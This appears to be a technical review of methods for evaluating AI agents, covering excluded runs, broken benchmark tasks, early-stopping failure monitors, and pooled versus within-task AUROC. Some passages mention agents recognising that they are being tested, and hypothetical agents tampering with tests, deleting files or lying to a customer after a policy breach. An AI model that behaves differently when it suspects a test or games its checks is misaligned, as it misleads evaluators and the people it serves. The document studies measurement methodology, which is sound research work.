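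To help tell these cases apart, the tester can hide the agent's messages from the judge and ask it to score only the simulated user and environment. Most of the 20 runs should still get high fault scores if the environments were poor, but most scores should fall if the judge was reacting to the agent. The check is imperfect because the simulated user responds to what the agent does.

Dropping runs in which the agent recognised the test can also change the mix of scenarios. If the agent becomes suspicious mainly when the stakes are high, the remaining runs would mostly involve minor temptations. The measured rate would then describe the agent's behaviour in a milder test than the one the tester designed.

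This matters when comparing agents, because some mention tests far more often than others. In Souly and colleagues' study, with reasoning switched on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility of a test in 36.3 percent of cases, compared with 17.1 percent for an early version of Opus 4.5. Dropping those runs would remove more than twice as many of Sonnet's as of Opus's. Any difference between the remaining runs might then come from the agents being left with different scenarios, rather than from the agents themselves.

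Screening avoids this problem if every agent runs the same surviving scenarios. In *The Shadow Self*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) filtered duplicate and low-quality scenarios out of a safety test before giving the remaining ones to all 21 agents.

Petri's rollbacks cause a similar problem. The auditor often rolls back when the agent refuses or mentions a test, so keeping only the last branch discards earlier branches because of how the agent behaved. Suppose an agent says it is in a test in the first branch, politely refuses in the second and does harm in the third. Scoring only the last branch records harm but no suspicion of a test. Counting behaviour from any branch records both, and averaging across branches gives each a rate of one third. Souly and colleagues report all three figures.

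### Faults that only failed runs exposed

Even careful screening can miss many broken tasks. OpenAI worked with software engineers to create SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. Three experts independently reviewed each of the 1,699 candidate tasks for unclear instructions and unfair tests.

Even so, OpenAI later found serious faults in 59 percent of the 138 tasks in the audit mentioned earlier. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the model o3 had not solved the audited tasks consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. The faulty tasks, about 82 of them, make up at least 16 percent of the set that the experts had approved. In one task, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the instructions.

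Auto Benchmark Audit, which examines tasks before they run, flagged only 21 of the same 500 as having major faults, though it may have applied a stricter definition. The failed runs probably helped the engineers by showing which tasks deserved a closer look and by providing some correct solutions that the tests had wrongly rejected. It is hard to think of every correct solution from the instructions alone.

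Failures don't expose every broken task, however, because an agent that has learned the answer can still pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, apparently because it had seen the answers or related material in training. In one case, the instructions left out a detail that the model recalled from the software's release notes.

Tests that are too lenient also hide faults, because incomplete solutions pass. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* examines SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement benchmark. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks based on their instructions, tests and models' attempts. Five engineers then reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken. In a separate review, AI agents and a researcher judged 200 to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark is broken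 and has withdrawn its recommendation.

For 9.4 percent of SWE-Bench Pro tasks, the engineers' main complaint was that the tests were too lenient. Testers who look for faults only among failed runs will rarely find these tasks, and their corrected score will be too high. Suppose an agent passes 70 of 100 tasks, but 10 of those passes come from lenient tests and 10 of the 30 failures come from unfair ones. Removing only the unfair failures gives 70 out of 90, or 78 percent. Removing the lenient passes as well gives 60 out of 80, or 75 percent.

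These audits covered programming tasks, but safety scenarios may have a similar fault. If no agent does harm in a scenario, the agents may be safe, or the scenario may never give them a real opportunity to do so. Anthropic suggests trying new Petri scenarios on older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which misbehave more readily. Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom in a similar way, by instructing models to show ten unusual behaviours. Bloom's results differed clearly between the instructed and ordinary models for nine of the ten. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often as the instructed one.

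### Safeguards for removing scenarios and runs

Testers should write their exclusion rules before they see any results. The rules should be specific, such as "drop the run if the simulated customer leaves before the agent can act", because a vague rule like "drop runs that look wrong" lets testers remove inconvenient results. Numerical thresholds should also be set in advance, since someone who can see how the results change when the cut-off moves from 7 to 6 or 8 may choose the figure they prefer. A fixed rule can still be biased if it depends on the agent's behaviour, so it makes sense to base it on the scenario, the simulator or the software wherever possible. If the scenario itself is broken, the tester should remove it for every agent in the comparison.

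Publishing the number of exclusions for each reason and each agent, along with the rate before and after filtering, also helps readers work out how much the exclusions could matter. In the invented example above, the tester kept 80 runs, of which 19 were harmful. The rate over all 100 runs would be 19 percent if none of the 20 dropped runs would have been harmful under valid conditions, and 39 percent if all of them would have been. This wide range is a good reason to repair and rerun the dropped scenarios if the budget allows.

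The last safeguard is to run a random sample of the rejected scenarios. Suppose the shop drafts 1,000 scenarios and its screen rejects 200. The 800 it keeps are all sound, and the agent fails 32 of them, or 4 percent. The tester then runs 40 of the rejected scenarios, chosen at random. Ten are broken, but the other 30 are sound, and the agent fails 6 of those, or 20 percent.

The screen rejects sound scenarios in which the agent fails five times as often as in the ones it keeps. Scaling the sample up to all 200 rejected scenarios suggests that about 150 were sound and that the agent would fail about 30 of them. That would raise the failure rate across all sound scenarios from 4 percent to about 6.5 percent (62 of 950). This estimate is rough because the sample has only 30 usable runs, but the extra runs would cost less than $20 at the τ-bench airline price of $0.44 each.

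## How much is saved by stopping a run that looks set to fail?

On programming tasks, cautious early stopping has saved between almost nothing and about a quarter of an agent's work. Stopping runs more readily can save more than half, but it also ends many runs that would have succeeded. The harm from wrongly stopping a run depends on why the agent is running. A company using an agent for real work loses one result and can try again, but a tester may wrongly record the run as a failure.

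### How EarlyEval decides when to stop

Shi and colleagues designed EarlyEval for testers who run many agents on the same tasks. Their example is an agent that had to fix a function returning file paths with the wrong kind of slash. The agent reproduced the bug by step 20, made the correct one-line change at step 23 and spent the remaining 22 steps testing. An observer who knew the right answer could have ended the run at step 23 and recorded the same result for about half the cost.

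EarlyEval looks for such moments as follows:

1. It collects other agents' past runs on the same benchmark, along with their final results.
2. It cuts each run into partial runs, one ending at each step, and labels them all with the final result.
3. It describes each partial run with about 500 numbers. Some record the agent's behaviour, such as how many files it has read, whether it keeps repeating an action and whether any tests have passed. Others represent the text of the task, the agent's actions and the feedback. If the benchmark has a reference solution, a third group measures how far the agent's work overlaps with it.
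4. It trains two classifiers made of decision trees, one to predict success and one to predict failure.
5. It adjusts their scores on runs held back from training, so that a confidence of 95 percent should be right about 95 percent of the time.
6. It applies both classifiers after every step of a new run, and stops the run when either one passes its threshold.

Success and failure have different signs. A correct edit suggests that the run will succeed, while an agent that retries the same edit in response to the same error message is probably stuck. With separate classifiers for success and failure, confidence can be low in both, in which case the agent continues. Each check takes less than a millisecond on an ordinary processor, so checking every step adds almost no computing time.

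To check whether EarlyEval works on an unfamiliar agent, Shi and colleagues trained it on runs from all but one agent, tested it on the agent left out, and repeated this for every agent. They used more than 21,000 runs by 16 agents on SWE-bench Verified, 37 on TerminalBench (command-line tasks) and 22 on Toolathlon. Because many TerminalBench agents share a language model or the software around it, Shi and colleagues tested EarlyEval twice on that benchmark, first removing from the training data every run that used the same model as the agent being tested, then every run that used the same software.

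### Savings and errors on three benchmarks

| Benchmark | Threshold | Steps saved | Input tokens saved | Average change in success rate | Correct failure predictions | Correct success predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.95 | 26.0% | 32.7% | 1.1 points | 96.7% | 93.9% |
| TerminalBench, new model | 0.90 | 25.4% | 42.7% | 2.1 points | 89.4% | 82.7% |
| TerminalBench, new software | 0.85 | 17.7% | 29.2% | 2.0 points | 91.8% | 69.0% |
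| Toolathlon | 0.90 | 23.0% | 44.1% | 0.9 points | 96.6% | None made |

Shi and colleagues report that stopping runs early saves 13 to 26 percent of steps overall, with 89 to 97 percent accuracy. The 13 percent figure is for TerminalBench with new software, where they used only the failure classifier because the success classifier was unreliable. Token savings are larger than step savings because the model rereads the whole conversation at each step, so late steps use the most tokens.

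The changes in success rate are small partly because of how Shi and colleagues chose the thresholds. For each benchmark, they picked the lowest threshold that kept the average change within about two points. A tester with a new agent has to set the threshold without knowing the true success rate.

Errors in opposite directions partly cancel out in the score. On SWE-bench Verified, EarlyEval stopped about 174 of an average agent's 500 runs. It wrongly recorded about six failures as successes and two successes as failures, which raised the score by only 0.8 points. At a threshold of 0.75, it saved 63 percent of the steps but recorded about 47 wrong results per agent, while the score changed by an average of 4.1 points, or about 20 tasks. The number of wrong results therefore matters, as well as the change in score, to anyone who wants to know which tasks an agent failed.

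EarlyEval hardly changed the ranking of agents. On SWE-bench Verified, 13 of the 16 agents kept their positions, and the correlation between the old and new rankings was at least 0.959 on every benchmark. But these agents' scores often differ by many points, while a developer may be looking for an improvement of one or two. EarlyEval lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score by 1.4 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 0.2, which is enough to hide a small difference between them. Shi and colleagues recommend EarlyEval for comparisons during development and full runs for published scores.

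Running a random 350 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified is much simpler than using EarlyEval and works about as well. It would save 30 percent of the cost. For an agent that solves 70 percent of the tasks, the measured score would differ from the full score by about 1.1 points on average, the same as with EarlyEval. It also needs no past runs. However, EarlyEval gives a result for every task and should compare better on small benchmarks, where random samples are less precise. A tester can also combine the two methods.

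EarlyEval relies mostly on measurements of the agent's behaviour. Removing them reduced the saving on SWE-bench Verified from 26.0 to 16.4 percent of steps, whereas removing the reference solution reduced it only to 24.7 percent. However, the training data included other agents' runs on the same tasks, so the classifiers may partly be detecting hard tasks rather than bad runs. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues investigate this problem.

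Predictions can be less reliable on unfamiliar tasks. *Divergent Paths* (2026) tested a similar predictor on τ²-Bench customer-service tasks that were not in its training data. At a threshold of 0.9, the predictor stopped 45 percent of runs and saved 20 percent of the steps, but only 84 percent of its predictions were right. A tester who recorded those predictions as results would be wrong about 7 percent of all runs. Lowering the threshold to 0.8 roughly doubled the saving but reduced the accuracy to 74 percent.

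### Reading the agent's internal activity

A language model's internal activity can reveal a likely failure before its behaviour does. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of three small open models as they played TextCraft, a text-based crafting game, and shopped in WebShop, a simulated store. In TextCraft, the classifiers predicted failure with an AUROC of up to 0.86 after a single round.

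Ruan and colleagues' system checks the agent after each of the first six rounds and stops it if the predicted risk is too high. A successful run must pass every check, so mistaken stops can add up. If two checks each stop 2 percent of successful runs, together they could stop from 2 percent (if they stop the same runs) to 4 percent (if they stop different ones). The user chooses the share of successful runs that must pass all six checks. The program tries 46,656 combinations of strictness levels and picks the one that saves the most while meeting that target on a separate set of runs.

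| Successful runs that should survive | Generated tokens saved, weakest to strongest result | Saved with only one check |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 25–60% | 3–40% |
| 95% | 14–45% | 1–26% |
| 97% | 7–32% | 0–16% |

The tester can also get a formal guarantee about how often the system stops runs that would have succeeded, by fixing all the thresholds and then trying them on new successful runs. If none of 59 successful runs is stopped, the tester can be 95 percent confident that at least 95 percent of successful runs will survive. A 99 percent survival rate requires 299 successful runs without a false abort. These figures apply the 3/n rule from rare-failure testing to false aborts.

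The savings in the table rely on a safety margin instead of this formal guarantee. When Ruan and colleagues repeated one TextCraft experiment 20 times with that margin, survival fell below the 90 percent target in four repetitions and below the 95 percent target in one. The formal guarantee also has a limit: it covers only runs like those used to set the thresholds, so a new set of tasks requires new thresholds. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which rules out most closed models.

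### A worked example with 100 runs

A monitor that reads only the agent's messages and tool results can also work with closed models. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict failure from the task description and the agent's last eight steps. The training data included final results and the number of required tests the agent's unfinished code would have passed at each step.

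The next table applies their results for the open model Qwen3.6-27B on SWE-bench Verified to 100 runs. Without a monitor, 67 would succeed and 33 would fail.

| Target for false aborts | Failures caught | Successes lost | Successes left | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of successful runs | 10 | 3 | 64 | 20% |
| 10% | 15 | 7 | 60 | 28% |
| 15% | 19 | 10 | 57 | 38% |
| 20% | 21 | 13 | 54 | 45% |
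| 25% | 23 | 16 | 51 | 49% |

Even the strictest setting stops about one successful run for every three failures, because there are twice as many successful runs as failures. Loosening the target brings diminishing returns. Moving from 5 to 10 percent stops five more failures and four more successes, while moving from 20 to 25 percent stops two more failures and three more successes.

The loosest setting looks best if the company only cares about the cost of each success. It uses 51 percent of the tokens to produce 51 successes instead of 67, so each success costs about a third less. But if the company needs all 67 tasks done, it has to pay for further attempts at the other 16, which are probably harder than average.

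Across four agents, the monitor saved 15 to 20 percent of tokens with the target at 5 percent. Much of this saving came from stopping long runs. For Qwen3.6-27B, a rule based only on the number of steps saved 11 percent at the same target. Wang and colleagues set the thresholds on the same runs they used to report results, but a check with separate tasks gave almost the same figures.

They also tried using the saved tokens for a second attempt. The new run starts without the old conversation, but the agent can inspect the code changes from the stopped run and use or discard them. With the 25 percent target, this recovered nearly seven of the 23 failures caught and lost only one or two of the 16 interrupted successes. The success rate rose from 66.6 to 71.8 percent, but the method used 44 percent more tokens than a single run without a monitor. Restarting without the old changes raised the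 rate to only 66.8 percent. In an evaluation, a tester has to report such scores separately, as with any other retries.

### Asking the agent for a forecast

The agent itself could also predict whether it will finish. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded runs by five models, replayed each run up to successive steps and asked the same model how much more it would need to spend. The model could answer with a range or declare that finishing within the budget was impossible. Stopping at the first "impossible" would have saved 28 to 64 percent of the tokens in failed runs and lowered success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. These savings don't account for the tokens used to ask for the forecasts.

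The models usually overestimated the chance of success. In runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of the budget. Evidence of trouble often appears earlier. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), an AI-assisted analysis of 95 failed runs by teams of agents, found that most of the trajectories already contained evidence that could have stopped the run, but no agent used it.

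*BAGEN* reports false-abort rates of 2.2 to 6.6 percent per forecast. The chance of losing a run that would have succeeded is higher, because one wrong forecast is enough to stop it. If each forecast had an independent 2 percent chance of being wrong, a run with ten forecasts would have an 18 percent chance of a false abort.

One unusual task also produced 545 of the 562 false alarms. It simulated a warehouse business, and Lin and colleagues had deliberately made half of its targets unreachable. SWE-bench produced no false alarms in 512 forecasts per model, and stopping would have saved 7 to 51 percent of the tokens in failed runs.

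### When monitoring costs more than it saves

Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, included the cost of the monitor in their calculations. Let g be the share of running costs that stopping avoids, m the cost of monitoring as a share of running costs, and r the share of successful runs that the monitor stops. Compared with running everything, the cost of each success changes by a factor of:

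(1 − g + m) ÷ (1 − r)

Stopping therefore lowers the cost per success only if g is greater than m + r. A strong language model can predict well and still not meet this condition. Claude Opus 5 was the best predictor in the study, with an AUROC of 0.75 on Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs on SWE-bench Verified. It avoided 16 percent of the running costs, but its checks cost 45 percent as much as the runs, so each success became 35 percent more expensive.

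Liang and colleagues instead trained five copies of a small open model to read the agent's last three steps, and averaged their scores. This monitor checks the run at step 5 and every three steps after that, and each check costs about a fortieth of a cent. They set the thresholds so that the monitor would stop no more than 5 percent of successful runs in a separate sample, then tested it on two benchmarks.

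| Benchmark and agent | Failures caught | Successes lost | Change in cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | 6 of 119 | 3 of 306 | −4.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 99 | 0 of 326 | +0.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | 30 of 69 | 40 of 144 | −24.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 of 106 | 9 of 107 | −30.6% |

With GPT-5.6 Luna, the same threshold stopped 1 percent of successful runs on SWE-bench Verified and 28 percent on SWE-bench Pro. A tester could not have predicted this difference from the AUROC, which was about 0.62 on Verified and 0.61 on Pro. Successful runs were longer on SWE-bench Pro, which gave the monitor more chances to stop them by mistake. A false-abort target is therefore reliable only if the tester checks it on successful runs from the benchmark being used.

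How a run looks partway through can be misleading. In one run, the agent repeatedly struggled to get its terminal working, and the monitor put its risk of failure at 96 percent at step 20, but it later solved the task. In another, the agent's own tests passed and it was ready to finish, so the monitor's estimate never rose above 55 percent, but its solution was wrong. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that apparent mistakes often do no damage. They restarted agents from different points in failed runs and compared their chances of success. At 66 percent of the steps that AI judges had labelled as the first mistake, the chance of success did not drop.

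### Why the published savings cannot be ranked

The five main studies measure different things, as the next table shows.

| Study | What the predictor reads | Reported saving | Reported false aborts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Behaviour, text and any reference solution | 13–26% of steps in all runs | 3–11% of predicted failures |
| Ruan and colleagues | Internal activity | 14–45% of generated tokens in all runs | Target of 5% of successful runs |
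| Wang and colleagues | Task and last eight steps | 15–20% of tokens in all runs | Target of 5% of successful runs |
| Lin and colleagues | The agent's own forecast | 28–64% of tokens in failed runs | 2–7% of forecasts in successful runs |
| Liang and colleagues | Last three steps | Between a 31% cut and a 0.2% rise in cost per success | 0–28% of successful runs |

The largest saving, 64 percent, applies only to failed runs. If those runs use half of all tokens, the overall saving is 32 percent, before subtracting the compute used for the forecasts. A reduction in cost per success is a different measure because it already accounts for runs that would have succeeded but were stopped.

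The agents and tasks differ as well. Stopping runs early saves more with a weak agent that often gets stuck for dozens of steps than with a strong one that fails after submitting a plausible answer. A fair comparison would apply all five predictors to the same runs, set the same limit on the share of successful runs each may stop, and include the cost of monitoring.

### Saving compute and recording a score

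When an agent is doing real work, the reason to stop a run early is that it will probably produce nothing useful. Predicted success is a poor reason to stop, because the user still needs the finished work. In an evaluation, the tester needs only the test result, so stopping after a predicted success can save money too. Testers can also use reference solutions and other agents' past runs to predict the outcome, but these are rarely available for a new piece of real work.

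But stopping a run that would have succeeded does more damage in an evaluation than in ordinary use. On SWE-bench Pro, the monitor built by Liang and colleagues cut GPT-5.6 Luna's cost per success by 24 percent. A company using the model might welcome that, but if a tester counted every stopped run as a failure, Luna's measured success rate would fall from 68 to 49 percent. Repeating the test would not average out the error, because stopping runs early can never raise the score.

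As with rejected scenarios, the tester can estimate the error from a random sample, here by letting some flagged runs finish. Suppose the monitor flags 300 of the shop's 1,000 runs, and 600 of the other 700 succeed. If three of 30 randomly chosen flagged runs succeed, the overall success rate is about 63 percent, rather than the 60 percent obtained by counting every flagged run as a failure, although it could plausibly be from 61 to 68 percent. Letting more flagged runs finish would narrow this range but reduce the saving.

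### What a safety tester loses

None of these studies measured harmful behaviour, so their relevance to safety testing is an inference. The main risk of stopping early is missing something harmful that the agent would do after its success or failure at the task already seems clear. In the bug-fixing example, a tester who stopped at step 23 would miss any damage in the remaining 22 steps, such as the agent deleting the wrong files while tidying up. A struggling agent might also tamper with the tests after its honest attempts fail, and testers would not see this if a monitor had already stopped the run as likely to fail.

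Stopping a run after the harm has begun also loses information. Once the shop's agent has wrongly refunded $80, the tester knows it broke the policy. The rest of the run would show whether the agent admits the mistake, lies to the customer about the policy or pays her a second time.

If the tester counts stopped runs as harmless, the measured rate of harm will be too low. Suppose an agent does harm in 10 of 1,000 runs, and in five of those the harm comes after the point where a monitor might stop the run. A monitor that stops 35 percent of runs, whether or not they are harmful, would hide about two of the ten cases. If it stopped 80 percent of the harmful runs, perhaps because they tend to be long and go badly, it would hide four, and the measured rate would fall from 1 to 0.6 percent.

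Training a classifier to predict harm directly would not solve the problem. On SWE-bench Verified, EarlyEval recorded the wrong result for about 1.7 percent of all runs. This matters little when an agent succeeds 70 percent of the time, but if only 1 percent of runs were harmful, wrong results at the same rate would outnumber the harmful runs. Like the predictors of rare failures, such a classifier could also miss new kinds of harm.

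Stopping is safer when a fixed rule detects that harm, such as the deletion of a database, has already happened and the tester only needs to count such cases. If the budget is too small to run every scenario to the end, running a random selection to the end makes more sense. The estimate of harm will be less precise, but it won't be biased by missing what the agent might have done after an early stop.

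## Do failure predictors recognise a bad run or only a hard task?

Early in a run, failure predictors mostly recognise hard tasks. Agents fail some tasks far more often than others, so a predictor can separate failures from successes across a benchmark without using any information from the run itself. Knowing which tasks are hard helps a tester decide what to run, but not which of two attempts at the same task to stop.

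### Two Django tasks

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues illustrate the problem with two tasks from SWE-bench Verified, both repairs to the web framework Django. One agent attempted each task ten times, solving task 10914 nine times and task 10973 once. A predictor could give every attempt its task's failure rate as a risk score, without using any information from the run.

| Task | Risk score | Failed runs | Successful runs |
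|---|---|---|---|
| 10914 (easy) | 0.1 | 1 | 9 |
| 10973 (hard) | 0.9 | 9 | 1 |

The ten failed and ten successful runs form 100 failed-successful pairs. In 81 of them, the failed run comes from the hard task and the successful one from the easy task, so the predictor ranks them correctly. In one pair the tasks are reversed, so it ranks them incorrectly. In the other 18, both runs come from the same task and therefore have the same score, and AUROC counts a tie as half. The overall AUROC is (81 + 9) ÷ 100, or 0.90. Within each task every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5, no better than guessing.

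With a threshold halfway between the two scores, this monitor would stop all ten attempts at the hard task, including the one that succeeded, and let all ten attempts at the easy task continue, including the one that failed. Yet its AUROC is 0.90, which looks good enough for a monitor.

### How pooling hides the difference

Some collections of runs contain several models, so Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compare runs within a unit, meaning one model on one task. They split the AUROC over all runs into two parts:

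A(pooled) = w × A(within) + (1 − w) × A(cross)

A(within) covers pairs from the same unit, A(cross) covers pairs from different units, and w is the share of pairs that come from the same unit. If a unit has P failed and N successful runs, then:

w = (sum of P × N over all units) ÷ (total failed runs × total successful runs)

For the two Django tasks, w is 0.18 and A(cross) is 81/82, or about 0.988, so the formula gives 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988, which is 0.90 again.

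With more tasks, w shrinks quickly, because each run can be paired with many more runs of other tasks. If 500 tasks all had the same mix of failures and successes, w would be 1/500, or 0.2 percent. It is usually smaller, because a task that the agent always solves or always fails has no pairs of a failed and a successful run. In one collection with ten runs of each of 500 tasks, w was 0.068 percent. If two predictors did equally well across tasks in that collection, but one perfectly separated the good and bad runs of each task while the other guessed, the first would have a pooled AUROC only 0.0003 higher.

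Researchers who study how language models reason have found the same thing. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, points out that if a model attempts each problem only once, w is zero, so even a high pooled AUROC cannot show that a predictor has learned anything about the attempt. Bulut rebuilt a published type of predictor that uses a model's internal activity during the first few tokens of its answer to a maths problem. After four tokens, the pooled AUROC was 0.849, but the AUROC within each problem was 0.496. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) tested a measure of how certain a model is of its words. The measure put correct and incorrect answers in the right order in 80 percent of pairs from different questions, but in only 58 percent of pairs from the same question. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) also reports that performance drops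 sharply when only attempts at the same question are compared.

### Monitors tested on repeated runs

To test agent monitors in this way, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used public collections in which agents had attempted the same tasks several times.

| Collection | Runs | Tasks | Models | Units with both failures and successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, software repair | 80,036 | 3,591 | 3 Llama models | 22% |
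| SWE-rebench, software repair | 67,074 | 6,306 | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 28% |
| LiveClawBench, ten kinds of work | 6,834 | 134 | 17 | 22% |
| Latent Programming Horizons, software repair | 10,000 | 500 | 2 open models | 35% and 41% |

Only units with both failed and successful runs can show whether a predictor recognises a bad run rather than a hard task. In these collections, more than 99.93 percent of the possible pairs of a failed run and a successful run come from different units.

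A score based only on how often the same model failed the same task in its other runs had a pooled AUROC of 0.945 on the SWE-agent collection. This matches the best published predictors, even though the score uses no information about the current run. On LiveClawBench, the benchmark's own labels for difficulty and type of work had a pooled AUROC of 0.826. Predictors using the early part of each run reached only 0.73 to 0.75 pooled and 0.50 to 0.54 within the same task. A developer choosing by pooled AUROC would therefore have picked the labels, even though they are identical for every attempt at a task.

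Existing monitors did little better at telling bad runs from good ones within the same task. The published system Automata reduces a run to a path through a small set of states. Shi and colleagues built EarlyEval to stop test runs early.

| Monitor | Point in the run | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automata | After one turn | 0.565 | 0.507 |
| EarlyEval | Before the agent acts | Up to 0.72 | 0.500 |
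| EarlyEval | At the end | Up to 0.77 | Below 0.58 |

After one step, EarlyEval's within-task AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.52. This was a harder test than the one Shi and colleagues used, because EarlyEval had no access to other agents' runs of the same tasks. Those runs would help it estimate how hard a task is, but it is less clear that they would help it distinguish one attempt from another.

The published version of Automata also relied on information that isn't available during a run. It made its prediction a quarter of the way through, and that point can't be identified until the run ends. Long runs fail more often, so the timing of the prediction reveals something about the result. Automata had an AUROC of 0.63 at the quarter mark, compared with 0.57 at a fixed turn with about as much of the run to work from.

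The agent's internal activity was not much more informative. Simple classifiers using this activity from the first ten turns had an average within-task AUROC of 0.509 for one open model and 0.513 for the other. There were enough data for the second model to rule out a value above about 0.55, but not a weaker signal. Across all tasks, three simple measures of how long the run had lasted predicted failure better than the internal activity did, but they were also at chance within a task.

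This seems to contradict Ruan and colleagues, whose classifiers could predict failure in a crafting game after a single round. However, they pooled runs from many tasks, so some of the apparent accuracy may come from differences in task difficulty. They also used much smaller models in short games, where an early mistake may be easier to see. Their agents attempted each crafting task eight times and each shopping task four times, so the same data could be used to measure how well the classifiers distinguish failed from successful runs of the same task.

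### Later steps and weaker agents

Predictors do better as a run goes on. The next table follows one that read the SWE-agent runs turn by turn.

| Turns completed | Runs still going | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79,929 | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| 5 | 77,951 | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| 10 | 63,657 | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| 20 | 35,554 | 0.746 | 0.653 |

When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues followed only the runs that lasted at least ten turns, the within-task AUROC still rose, from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten, so short runs dropping out could explain only part of the rise. However, waiting leaves less to save, because more than half of the runs had ended by turn 20.

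Stronger agents' failures were also harder to predict. Across the 17 models on LiveClawBench, the within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model but 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. On the SWE-agent tasks, it was 0.636 after ten turns for the smallest Llama model and 0.569 for the largest. On SWE-rebench, where the agent used a stronger model, it stayed at about 0.5 for the first 20 turns. The models differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that greater ability makes failures harder to predict. It is plausible, though, that a weak agent repeating a broken command looks different from a successful agent, while a strong agent's wrong solution can look much like a right one. If so, these monitors will become less useful as agents improve.

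*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) examined 60,000 runs and found that attempts at the same task often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens and then follow quite different strategies. Predictors therefore have early differences to work with, but they can't yet identify which ones affect the outcome.

### Choosing tasks or stopping runs

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues then asked which kind of information is more useful when the number of tokens is fixed. They replayed recorded runs instead of making new ones. At each step, a program picked a task, drew one of its recorded runs at random, subtracted the tokens that run had used from the budget, and counted the run's result. It dropped each task once it was solved and continued until the tokens ran out.

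With Qwen3.6-35B as the agent and a budget of 2 million tokens, the results were:

| How the program chose the next task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Each task in turn | 53.0 |
| Starting from another model's results and updating after each run | 162.0 |
| A fixed ranking based on another model's results | 166.6 |
| Perfect knowledge of each task's success rate | 172.9 |

Across the study's budgets and collections, ranking tasks by difficulty solved up to 3.5 times as many as taking them in turn. Some of this advantage came from knowing each task's average cost, which the program calculated from the full set of recorded runs. A real user wouldn't have those runs in advance.

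Stopping runs did not help on 250 tasks with the other open model, Laguna-XS.2. When the program used the Automata monitor after five turns to decide which runs to stop, it solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than when it chose tasks well, and no more than when it took them in turn. Adding the monitor to good task choice lowered the total by 0.6 to 4.2 tasks, which could be due to chance.

To find out how accurate a monitor would have to be, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues simulated monitors of known accuracy. On the Laguna runs, stopping began to help at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens and about 0.93 with 5 million. The real monitors scored 0.50 to 0.55 early in a run. On SWE-rebench, even a perfect monitor made no difference until the budget reached 25 million tokens, probably because a small budget goes to tasks the agent usually solves, leaving few failures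 to stop.

These results apply most directly to a company that wants as much finished work as possible. A tester who ran only the easiest tasks would overstate the agent's success rate.

### Hard issue, weak model or bad run

An alarm is more useful if it comes with a reason, because different failures call for different responses. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, distinguish three causes of failure when agents repair software:

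| Cause | What it means | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Hard issue | Most models fail it | Stop, or ask a person |
| Weak model | This model fails many issues | Switch to a stronger model |
| Bad run | The same model solves the issue in other attempts | Try again |

An imaginary set of issues shows what happens when an alarm confuses a hard task with a bad run. Half of the issues are easy, and the agent solves them 90 percent of the time. The rest are hard, and it solves them 10 percent of the time. In 100 runs, the agent fails about 45 times on hard issues and 5 times on easy ones. A predictor that only recognises difficulty flags the 45 failures on hard issues and misses the other 5. Retrying the 45 rescues 4 or 5 runs, which is the same benefit as retrying the 5 it missed but takes nine times as many retries.

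To see whether real predictors behave like this, Shi and Assunção used 3,492 runs by seven recent models on SWE-bench Verified. They trained predictors on the text of unfinished runs, mostly with a simple method based on word frequencies. The table covers runs that were still going at step 20.

| AUROC | All runs | Same issue, different models | Pairs where the weaker model failed | Pairs where the stronger model failed |
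|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue's failure rate with other models | 0.924 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Model's overall failure rate | 0.567 | 0.724 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Predictor that reads the run so far | 0.630 | 0.610 | 0.687 | 0.416 |

The last two columns split the pairs from the same issue by whether the weaker or the stronger model failed. A predictor that recognised bad runs would score above 0.5, the level of guessing, in both columns. This one scored below 0.5 when the stronger model had failed. Its input didn't include the models' names, but it had apparently learned to recognise the weaker models from how they work and predicted that they would fail. Adding its score to the two failure rates lowered the pooled AUROC by 0.001.

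Each model attempted each issue only once here, so these pairs can't show whether a predictor separates good and bad runs by the same model. To test this, Shi and Assunção used two older Llama models that had attempted each of 522 issues at least four times. Differences between issues explained 53 percent of the variation in results, and differences between attempts explained 42 percent. (For the two Django tasks, the split would be 64 and 36 percent.) Bad runs are therefore common, and trying again can help, but the predictors can't pick out the runs where it would.

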